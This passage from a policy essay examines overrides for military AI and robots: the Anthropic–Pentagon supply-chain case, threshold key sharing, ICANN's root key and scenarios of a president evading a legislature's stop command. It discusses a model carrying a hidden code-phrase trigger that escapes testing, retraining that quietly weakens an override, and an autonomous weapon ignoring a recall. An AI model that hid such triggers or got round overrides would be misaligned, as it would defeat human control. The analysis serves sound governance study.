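Two episodes had added to his distrust. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the limits.

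A phone call of that kind would be a crude approval requirement held by a private company, and a commander would understandably object. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation abroad, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that the company did not object to that use.

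Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, answered the technical accusation in a sworn declaration:

- Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. After deployment it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it.
- The model does not change or degrade by itself.
- Anthropic cannot patch a model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new one to replace the old one.
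- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for use.

Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. If officers had broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

The government offered no evidence against this account. It later backed away from the claim about back-door access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether it could switch off Claude during an operation.

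That result depended on how the Pentagon had installed the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect uses Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored requests for risk. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see its scores. An army that relied on a company's ordinary online service would be much more exposed to that company, as Ukraine's army is with Starlink.

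### Control through new versions

In court, the government raised a different risk, that Anthropic could secretly change Claude's behaviour before delivering it. This argument was more successful. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

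Lin describes an incident of this type at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic's commercial model refused some requests from staff, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. Nothing suggested that Anthropic had meant any harm, so the incident is poor evidence that it would sabotage the Pentagon. But it does show that a supplier's training decisions can interrupt a government's work without anyone using an off switch.

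Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

The Pentagon could keep an old version for years without any loss in performance, but other armies would be getting better models in the meantime. Sooner or later the Pentagon would want a new version, and Anthropic would have decided how that version behaved. The Pentagon could reject it, but that power is a check only if testers can tell how the new version behaves.

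The testers give each model requests that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. They would quickly notice a model that refused to analyse any military target, but a rare fault would be much harder to find. Suppose a new version misbehaves on one request in a million and the testers try 100,000 requests. The chance that they see no fault is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 90%. If the fault appears only after a particular code phrase, testers who don't know the phrase may never find it.

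Judge Neomi Rao, one of the two in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin was also right that the government had produced no evidence that its tests were inadequate. She observed that many suppliers of military software could slip in unwanted functions. The danger is real, but it would be just as real if another company replaced Anthropic.

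Control through updates is also slow and clumsy. To spoil an operation through a new version, Anthropic would have to anticipate the operation during training, hide the change from the testers and wait for the Pentagon to install it. Anthropic could not see whether the change had worked, or cancel it. A company that learned tonight of a plan to attack parliament could not use an update to intervene until somebody installed it.

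The same channel might be more useful to someone who wanted to misuse the machines, because he would have time to prepare. Michael's worry about hidden biases is similar to Forethought's worry about secret loyalties. People who fear coups have as much reason as the Pentagon to worry about hidden biases.

A new version could also weaken an override without removing it. Suppose police robots need the Speaker's signature before they enter parliament, and a neural network decides whether a building is parliament. An update could leave the Speaker's key and the signature check unchanged but retrain the network so that it no longer recognised the side entrance as part of the building. An inspector who looked only at the key and the check would find both in order. This is a good reason to put as little of an override as possible inside the neural network. Retraining is less likely to weaken a stop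 command that cuts power to the motors than an approval requirement that depends on the robot's judgement.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results partly because the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
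| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts and hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

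Some of the most damaging evidence against the government's case came from its own conduct. On 4 March, the day after the formal designations, Michael told Amodei in a message about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Officials who expected sabotage would be unlikely to have done either. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

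The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote. Hegseth could therefore cut ties with the company entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

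Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

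Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better, but the wording also gives the majority's reading some support. The 2018 law refers to "any person" where the older one refers to "an adversary", and "manipulate" is a milder word than "subvert". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, so the two rulings are compatible.

Both disputes may continue. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse bases this on three major cases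 since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a suggestive but small sample. In the California case, the government had appealed against a preliminary order that Lin made in March, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should hold the switch

The Pentagon's best argument was that voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut his budget, but nobody elected Amodei. A company's owners can sell it, a foreign state can infiltrate it, and its next chief executive may have worse judgement. Even a well-meaning company knows little about a military operation it cannot see. An army with five AI suppliers might also have to work around five different sets of limits.

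Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, stresses the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The commander could be better off with a less capable tool than with one that might refuse a task mid-battle.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Anthropic argued more narrowly that the maker of a product knows its weaknesses and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe, provided it does so openly and the customer can go elsewhere. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers apparently found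 this reasonable and filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

The democratic argument is very strong against a company that could halt an operation at will, but weaker against one that announces its terms in advance and offers to leave. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and judges may not consider the question until long afterwards, if ever. An elected president can misuse force too, as Yoon did in South Korea. The argument therefore counts heavily against private control of overrides, but it does not show that the executive should control every override on its own machines, since a legislature is also elected.

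Another weakness of private companies as holders is that the executive can hurt them. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Its rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI for long. Anthropic held to its two limits anyway, but a legislature could not count on every company to do the same.

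### An override as a security defect

The Pentagon began using purchasing law to exclude Anthropic as a supplier the day after the company refused. It did not need to break into Claude or remove anything from it. Hegseth treated the company's ability to refuse as a flaw in the product, comparable to hidden malicious code, and an appeals court accepted that the law allowed him to.

An executive could try the same thing with an override. Under § 4713, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design so as to "deny" its use. Read literally, this definition covers a manufacturer that installs a court's stop command, and on the majority's reading the manufacturer's good intentions would not matter. No court has considered such a case. If a later law required the override, judges would probably give that law priority over a general rule about purchasing.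 But a legislature would be wise to settle the matter in advance by stating in the law that the override is not a supply-chain risk.

The law should also require every supplier to build in the override. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because, as he told Amodei, he had many others to choose from. If all of them had to build in the same override, he could not escape it by changing suppliers, though he could still ask Congress to repeal the law or have the army's own engineers remove the override. The trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Contractors facing that uncertainty are unlikely to volunteer an override that the customer doesn't want.

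A government's executive branch might be more willing to accept restraint from a court or legislature, which have legal authority that no company has. Much of the anger in 2026 was about what Hegseth called "unelected tech executives". Yet American federal judges are unelected too, and a commander who worries that his machines might stop in battle will worry no matter who controls the override. The case cannot establish how the Pentagon would treat a real override, because Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms. Claude would not have shut down if the Pentagon had ignored them, yet the Pentagon still went to great lengths to get rid of them.

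## Sharing the key among courts, legislatures and others

The Pentagon could put so much pressure on Anthropic partly because it was dealing with a single company. A court or parliament that held an override alone would have the same weakness, since a ruler who captured it would also capture the override. The main technical remedy is to divide the key with a threshold scheme. Clipper needed both of its agencies every time, but better methods allow rules such as requiring any three of five key holders.

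### Dividing a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The dealer gives each holder one point on the line, called a share:

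- The first holder gets f(1) = 10.
- The second gets f(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- The third gets f(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The second and third holders can find it by comparing shares. The line rises by 3 between their points, so they subtract 3 twice from the second holder's share of 2 to get −4, then add 11 to get 7. The other two pairs also get 7.

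The first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Depending on the slope, such a line could start at any number from 0 to 10, so she learns nothing about the secret from her share, however fast her computer is. To require three holders, the dealer adds an x² term, because it takes three points to determine that kind of curve.

As with Clipper, somebody could still copy the whole key when the dealer creates it or when the holders put it back together. Threshold signatures remove both risks. NIST describes them as a way to use a divided key without reconstructing it.

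To see how this works with the same numbers, suppose that signing a message means multiplying the key, 7, by a number that depends on the message, say 4. The result should be 28, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The first two holders know that the key equals twice the first share minus the second. The first holder calculates 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which leaves 3. The second calculates −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3 after adding 11. Anyone can add the two results to get 6, without either holder revealing her share or any computer containing the key. In this toy version, an eavesdropper could work back from the 6 to the key. Real schemes prevent this by mixing in a new random number each time, which the holders also generate jointly. The holders can create the key jointly too, so they need no dealer.

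A robot would check a signature made with a shared key like any other signature, with one public key. The mathematics is well understood, but official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST (2026) asked researchers in January to submit threshold schemes, and they gave 24 preview talks in September and October.

A simpler alternative is for the robot to store five public keys and count the valid signatures on an order. Everybody could then see who signed, which may be desirable when the signers are public officials. With a threshold signature, however, the holders can change without anyone touching the robots. To replace the shares, the holders add a second line that passes through zero, such as 4x. The shares become 3, 10 and 6, but the secret is still 7. An old share doesn't work with a new one, so a thief who steals one share this year and another next year gains nothing. A new Speaker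 can receive a new share after each election, but the old holders have to erase their shares, because anyone with enough old shares could still sign.

### How many holders to require

Requiring more holders to agree makes wrongful use of the override less likely, but makes it more likely that the override will be unavailable when needed. Suppose there are five holders, and each independently has a 5% chance of being controlled by someone who wants to misuse the override and a 20% chance of being unreachable when the country needs it. These figures are only illustrative.

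| Holders needed | Chance of wrongful use | Chance that the override fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

Suppose five holders share the key, and each is independently 95% likely to be sound and 80% likely to be reachable. If any one holder can act alone, the chance that wrongful use is possible is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, because all five must be sound to rule it out. If all five must act, the chance that the override fails because someone is unreachable is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise on these numbers. Requiring two of five might be better for a stop command that lasts only a day, since a wrongful stop would then do less harm.

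The table's figures are too optimistic because they depend on the five holders being independent. The holders might all buy the same signing device, or rely on the same contractor to maintain it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one event compromises all five. Under the three-of-five rule, the probability of wrongful use becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%, roughly 18 times higher than before. Requiring all five signatures would only lower it to about 2%. Beyond a certain point, making the holders less alike helps more than requiring more signatures.

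Failures are also likely to happen at the same time. The 20% figure might be about right for an ordinary day, but a plotter would choose a holiday weekend and cut the phone lines in the capital first.

### The internet's root key

The best-known shared key protects the Domain Name System, which turns names like example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Since 2010, the system's operators have signed its top level, the root zone, so that computers can detect forged entries. The non-profit organisation ICANN coordinates the system, and IANA, a part of ICANN, keeps the master key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, a device works only after three of its seven smart cards have activated it.

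The cards stay in deposit boxes inside a safe at each site, and volunteers from outside ICANN hold the keys to the boxes. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 of these volunteers, along with seven others who keep cards for recovering backups. The 21 come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Iceland and China. People directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, cannot serve.

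The volunteers normally meet ICANN staff every three months to sign new material. In February 2020, the lock on one safe failed just as technicians were about to replace it. A volunteer recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that a locksmith expected to drill the safe open in a few hours but took two days. The signing required three volunteers, and only three could stay.

Then the pandemic stopped people from travelling. On a mailing list in March, Kim Davies of IANA set out a plan for a ceremony without the volunteers in the room. Staff would use three volunteers' credentials, either by getting the box keys from them in advance or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. In the end, four volunteers sent their box keys to staff who stood in for them, according to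 Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The keys went to different people, and anyone could watch the ceremony online, as ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains. ICANN also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony that year.

ICANN seems to have acted sensibly and openly, and the volunteers cooperated. But it could have got around its own three-of-seven rule by drilling open the boxes, which were in its building. If a defence ministry kept the judges' cards in its safe, the judges would control them only as long as the ministry respected the arrangement. Holders of an override should keep their shares themselves, in places the executive does not control.

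The root key is also a poor model for speed. IANA expects an emergency ceremony to take place 48 to 72 hours after the announcement, according to its *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, whereas South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours. The internet can tolerate the delay because ICANN makes the signatures in advance. Replacing the key is slower still. IANA generated the current one in April 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Most of that time was needed to get the new public key onto computers around the world. An army could update its robots much faster, but if thieves stole a court's key, the court would depend on the army's technicians to install a new one.

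### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, held an election for officers using Helios, an online voting system. It divided the key to the results among three trustees. Counting the votes required all three, so that no two of them could secretly read individual ballots. One trustee then lost his private key for good, in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", and nobody could recover the result even though the other two had done their part.

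The association cancelled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, this time with a two-of-three rule. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key (another invented number), a three-of-three rule fails about 3% of the time and a two-of-three rule about 0.03%. But two dishonest trustees working together can now read the ballots.

These trustees were specialists with nothing to fear from anyone, and judges and politicians would probably lose keys at least as often. The association could repair the damage by spending a month on a new vote, but a parliament could not undo what the robots did after its stop command failed. Holders of an override would need regular drills with real signatures, perhaps on a few robots at a time, to discover lost keys before an emergency.

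### Chips that need several signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a shared key for AI hardware as a way to slow AI development if it became dangerous. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) suggests equipping industrial AI hardware with a security chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. By withholding signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

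The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not let one data centre run without letting them all run. Buterin likes this because governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI disaster. An ordinary law ordering companies to shut down would be much easier to weaken with exceptions. He would support the scheme only if liability rules proved too weak. He calls both measures stopgaps, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

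Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop everything, which suits people who mainly fear that nobody will stop in time. It also makes accidental shutdowns likely. If each body missed its signature in just 1% of weeks, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 79%. If two signatures were enough, it would be about 1.5%.

The all-or-nothing rule would be harder to accept in a national army than in Buterin's scheme, which would stop chips in every country at once, because an army's override would leave neighbouring countries armed. The rule would prevent a president from getting permits for loyal units only, but a parliament that wanted to stop the robots outside its own building would also have to stop the ones at the border. A country could issue separate permits for police and border forces, though the executive would then have a reason to move robots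 from one category to the other.

Researchers have also worked on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In these designs, a separate processor sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforces rules about how people may use the chip. The rules can change after the chip leaves the factory, and an update could require signatures from several parties. The signature requirement may be the most useful feature for overrides. If the same three of five holders also had to sign any software update for the robots, the executive could no longer delete the override by issuing an update alone. But the holders would have to understand what they were signing, and urgent repairs in wartime would have to wait for their signatures.

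None of this is close to finished. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for an international "Off Switch" for dangerous AI development, and they list the features it would need among roughly 400 open research questions.

### When the holders are silent

Buterin's chips have a renewal requirement, which fails in the opposite way from a stop command when the holders do nothing.

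| Event | Stop command | Renewal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler arrests the holders | The machines keep running | The machines stop when the permit expires |
| An enemy jams the link | The machines keep running, and nobody can stop them | The machines stop when the permit expires |
| The holders are slow or cannot agree | The machines keep running | The machines stop when the permit expires |
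| A thief gets enough shares | The thief can stop the machines | The thief can keep the machines running |

The threshold has opposite effects on a stop command and a renewal requirement. If three of five keyholders must sign to stop a ruler's robots, he can block the command by silencing any three, for example by locking them up without their devices. If three of the five must instead sign to keep the robots running, silencing three stops them. The ruler then needs three holders to sign each time the permit runs out, which is much closer to the old position of a ruler who needed soldiers to cooperate.

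But a foreign enemy could disarm the country by killing or jamming the same three holders, and a domestic political quarrel could also disarm it. The US Congress let funding for much of the government lapse for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. Soldiers kept reporting for duty, but robots with an expired permit would have stopped working. A minority of holders might also refuse to renew the permit until they got something they wanted, and two would be enough to block renewal if four of five had to sign.

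Long permits reduce these dangers but also weaken the restraint. ICANN's nine months of signatures were a sensible precaution in a pandemic, but if a parliament signed nine months of permits in advance, refusing to renew them would have no effect until the last one ran out. Whoever stored the unused permits would have the real power in the meantime.

The best arrangement probably combines expiring permits with a stop command. Police robots in the capital could run on permits lasting about a day, because a city can survive a day without them and they are the ones a plotter would use against parliament. Border forces could have permits that last for months, with a stop command for emergencies between renewals. A plotter could still try to bring the border forces to the capital, and the stop command would then be the only protection left.

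### Who should hold the shares

Courts are the obvious candidates to hold a key, because they already decide whether an order is lawful. A judge on night duty can sign off in minutes, but a full constitutional court may take months. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office four months after he declared martial law. Three of its nine seats were vacant when it received the case, and the acting president at first refused to fill them. An executive could likewise weaken a court's control of an override by leaving seats empty, without threatening anyone. A plotter willing to use threats would have only a few judges to find, and the government may employ their guards.

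A legislature is harder to intimidate because it has hundreds of members. South Korea's Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. With a threshold signature, its members could have signed from home. Each of the 300 members could hold a share on a personal device, and any 151 could issue the stop command. Closing off the building wouldn't stop them, though shutting down the mobile network might. A flaw in a common phone could also expose enough shares at once to issue the command. A legislature's independence also depends on the last election. Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly, but many presidents have a friendly majority, so it would make sense to give the leader of the opposition a separate share.

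The governors of a federation's states work in different cities, so nobody could easily arrest a dozen of them in one night, and each has their own voters, officials and police. But governors can want to stop the national government for bad reasons. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent in army troops to protect them. A governor with a stop command could have halted an automated version of those troops. Requiring governors from several regions to agree would make this less likely, but it would also make the command slower to use in an emergency.

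Foreign bodies are the hardest for a ruler to threaten or replace. They also have their own interests, and in the Security Council any permanent member could veto a decision to use the key. Few countries would let outsiders stop their army in a war, and voters would have good reason to object. A foreign court might be acceptable as one of five holders, since it could do nothing alone and could still sign if a plotter had seized everyone in the capital. The country would still have to trust it not to conspire with two domestic holders.

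Who chooses the keyholders matters more than how many there are. Suppose the president appoints two of the five and can count on both. Under the three-of-five rule, he then needs only one of the other three. If each of those three has the same 5% chance of being compromised, he has about a 14% chance of getting the third signature, compared with 0.12% when all five were independent.

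## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the cases so far concern access to messages, and a few concern control over weapons or military AI. The table below leaves out shutdown switches in AI chips, because nobody has shown that one exists.

| Case | Who held the access | Whom it was aimed at | Secret or declared | Could the target remove it? | Did outsiders use it? | Outcome |
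|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Two executive agencies | Anyone the police might wiretap | Declared, with a secret cipher | Yes, by faking the access field or buying another phone | No known case | Few people bought it |
| Greek phone exchanges | A phone company that had not bought the means to use it | Phone customers | Disclosed to the company in a letter | No | Yes, to tap about 100 people | A faulty update exposed the taps |
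| American wiretap systems | Phone companies, acting on court orders | Phone customers | Declared in law | No | Yes, hackers linked to China | Still compulsory |
| Crypto AG | The CIA and West German intelligence | Foreign governments | Secret | Yes, by buying other machines, but few did | Yes, apparently including the KGB | Worked for nearly half a century |
| TETRA's TEA1 cipher | Any government with enough computing power | Buyers of the export version | Secret | Only by adding their own encryption | No known attack, though researchers broke it | ETSI agreed to publish its ciphers |
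| Dual EC in Juniper firewalls | Probably the NSA | Firewall users | Public design, secret key | Not without Juniper's help | Yes, after replacing a constant | Juniper removed it |
| American nuclear code locks | The president and military commands | Crews, allies and thieves | Declared, with secret details | Yes, Strategic Air Command left its locks open | No known case | Still in use |
| F-35 support | The United States | Foreign air forces | Declared | Only slowly, by finding other parts and software | No known case | Still in service |
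| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX | Ukraine's army | Declared | Only by changing networks | No known case | Reported cut-off in 2022, which SpaceX disputes |
| Anthropic's two limits | Anthropic | The Pentagon | Declared | Yes, by changing suppliers | No | The Pentagon excluded the company |

Outsiders did the most damage where the targets had no control over the equipment. Greek phone customers could not inspect an exchange, and Juniper's customers could not see that an intruder had changed a constant. Targets who knew about a restraint and had access to it tended to escape it, as Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon did. An executive would know about an override and would keep the robots in its own depots, so a legislature should worry at least as much about the executive removing the override as about theft.

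Crypto AG's customers also had possession of their machines, but most of them did not know about the weakness. An override that courts and voters knew about could not depend on its users being unaware of it.

None of the holders was a court or legislature with a mechanism for stopping its own government's machines. Anthropic came closest, but it had only a contract. No thief is known to have used a stop command, and the outsiders in the table were all after information. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence about overrides, and probably a biased sample, because locks that deter thieves don't make the news.

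### From reading messages to stopping machines

Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act have already applied the Clipper argument to stop commands. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, concedes that the analogy is limited because Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a system. He thinks the problem is the same because in both cases the government deliberately builds a point of failure into something people depend on. That is true, but the difference between confidentiality and availability affects nearly every premise of the cryptographers' argument.

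The encryption debate's worry about keys that somebody must keep within reach also applies to a stop command, which its holders might need within minutes at any time. But they would use it far less often than police would use a key to phones. Police might ask phone makers to open thousands of phones a year, while South Korea went more than 40 years between declarations of martial law. A few well-chosen people can guard a key that they use only in drills. A renewal requirement loses much of this advantage, since daily permits mean 365 signings a year.

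Complexity is in one way a smaller problem for overrides than for encryption back doors, because checking a signature takes little code and an army has far fewer models of robot than the world has messaging apps. But overrides add a difficulty that back doors don't have, because the machine has to stop safely. A drone over a crowd needs somewhere to land, and a robot carrying a wounded officer has to put her down first. Designers would have to write and test a safe halt for every model, and each one could contain mistakes.

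A thief would clearly gain more from stealing an override than from stealing access to a wiretap system. A state planning an invasion might gain more from freezing an army for a day than from reading its messages for a year. Better security may not make up for this. If an override were a tenth as likely to be stolen as a wiretap system, but its theft did a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm would still be ten times as great.

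A wrongful stop is easier to notice than a compromised back door. Juniper distributed an intruder's constant for more than three years before anybody noticed, but if somebody halted every police robot in a capital, people would notice within minutes. The holders could then cancel the order and replace the stolen key. The thief also couldn't use that key to read old messages, as he could with a stolen escrow key. But even if a country noticed the stop at once, it could lose a war while its robots restarted. Visibility is more useful against a holder who abuses the override, because a court that grounded police drones for no good reason would have to explain itself the next day.

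One state's robots are also fewer and easier to guard than the world's phones. The state knows where they are, employs the people who maintain them and can insist on a single design for the override. Jurisdiction, which the cryptographers called perhaps the greatest obstacle to exceptional access, mostly stops being a problem when one country's court has the key to that country's machines. It becomes a problem again if the country exports them, because the buyer would have to trust that the seller had left no key of its own inside. European governments had this worry about the F-35.

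Finally, an override can be narrow. Robots could accept only stop commands that name their unit, and start again after 24 hours unless the key holders sign the command again. A stop forged with a stolen key would then lapse, because the thief could not renew it once the holders had replaced the key. Designers could also exempt air defences, though a plotter would look for ways to use any exempt system.

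How much of the cryptographers' argument applies depends on the type of override. Nearly all of it applies to takeover access, and much of it applies to a stop command that can reach a whole army. It applies least to an approval requirement for a few domestic orders, because someone who steals the approval key cannot use it to move or halt forces.

### Difficulties that encryption did not raise

A criminal with a Clipper phone could tamper with it, but he did not run the escrow system. An executive would normally control both the robots and the updates that determine whose key the robots accept.

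Stopping automated forces in wartime is dangerous even when the holders of the override have good legal grounds. Suppose a president uses an invasion as an excuse to cancel an election, and the robots holding back the invader are also guarding the closed polling stations. Narrow commands help if different units do the two jobs. If the same units do both, the holders must choose between tolerating an unlawful government and leaving the country undefended, and many would wait.

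Courts and legislatures still hesitate to confront the executive, and even a perfectly secure override is no use if those who control it will not agree to use it. A lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, describes American judges deferring to the executive in emergencies from the Civil War to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another piece from the institute, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, repeats an old remark that Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'". Its members often put party before the institution, so they find it hard to act together against a determined president.

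Takeover access adds a danger that has no close parallel in the encryption debate. A police officer who abuses exceptional access can read what he should not, while the rightful holder of takeover access could use it to carry out a coup.

An override may also get only one real test. Police would use exceptional access every week, find its faults and ask for repairs, whereas an override might go unused for decades before its first emergency. Drills help, but they can miss serious faults. A mechanism that fails 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing 20 drills in a row (0.9^20), and drills don't involve an opponent who jams the signal or arrests the override's holders. An override also works only if the machines obey it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a scenario in which an autonomous weapon ignores a recall because it conflicts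 with its mission.

### A president orders the legislature closed

Suppose a president has lost his majority. At 9 p.m. on a Friday he orders 2,000 police robots to surround the legislature and keep its members out. The Speaker, the leader of the opposition, the chief justice and two state governors each hold a share of the override's key, and any three of the five can use it.

With a stop command, three holders sign an order that names the units in the capital, and transmitters in several cities send it out. The robots halt where they are and the members walk past them. The president's best chance to prevent this comes beforehand, when his technicians could disconnect the receivers during routine maintenance. Disconnecting 50 of the 2,000 machines would be enough, because the stop command would halt the other 1,950 and leave his 50 as the only working robots in the city. On the day itself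 he could jam the signal, arrest three of the holders, or announce that the stop was a foreign cyber-attack and tell his technicians to restart the machines by hand.

A backup override that works outside the robots would make it harder to secretly strip a few of them of their built-in overrides. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product, Agent Kill Switch, that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work. If the robots needed the military network to operate, the override's holders might similarly be able to stop them by shutting them out of it.

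A foreign enemy with three stolen shares could halt the capital's police on the morning of an attack, and the army too if the same key worked on it. An enemy who preferred this president to his opponents could instead jam the stop command.

Under an approval requirement, the holders can protect the legislature by doing nothing, because the robots will not close it until three holders have signed the order. Arresting the holders would not help the president unless he could force three of them to sign. He would do better to get around the requirement. In the months beforehand, he could have an update shrink the area that the robots treat as the legislature. On the day, he could order them to "secure the government district" against terrorists, stop every car two streets away, and arrest members at home. A foreign enemy could not use the stolen key to move any robots, but it could kill three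 holders and send gunmen into the chamber. The robots would stay outside because too few holders would be left to approve their entry. The legislature would need human guards for that case.

A renewal requirement works more slowly. If the robots in the capital run on daily permits that expire at 6 a.m. and the holders refuse to sign the next one, the robots stop on Saturday morning. That gives the president nine hours to find three holders and make them sign, or almost 24 if he gives the order just after a renewal. Before giving the order, he might also set the robots' clocks back or use an earlier emergency to obtain a month of permits in advance. An enemy who killed three holders on Friday could leave the capital without police robots, but not until Saturday. An enemy with a stolen key could forge permits for a friendly president.

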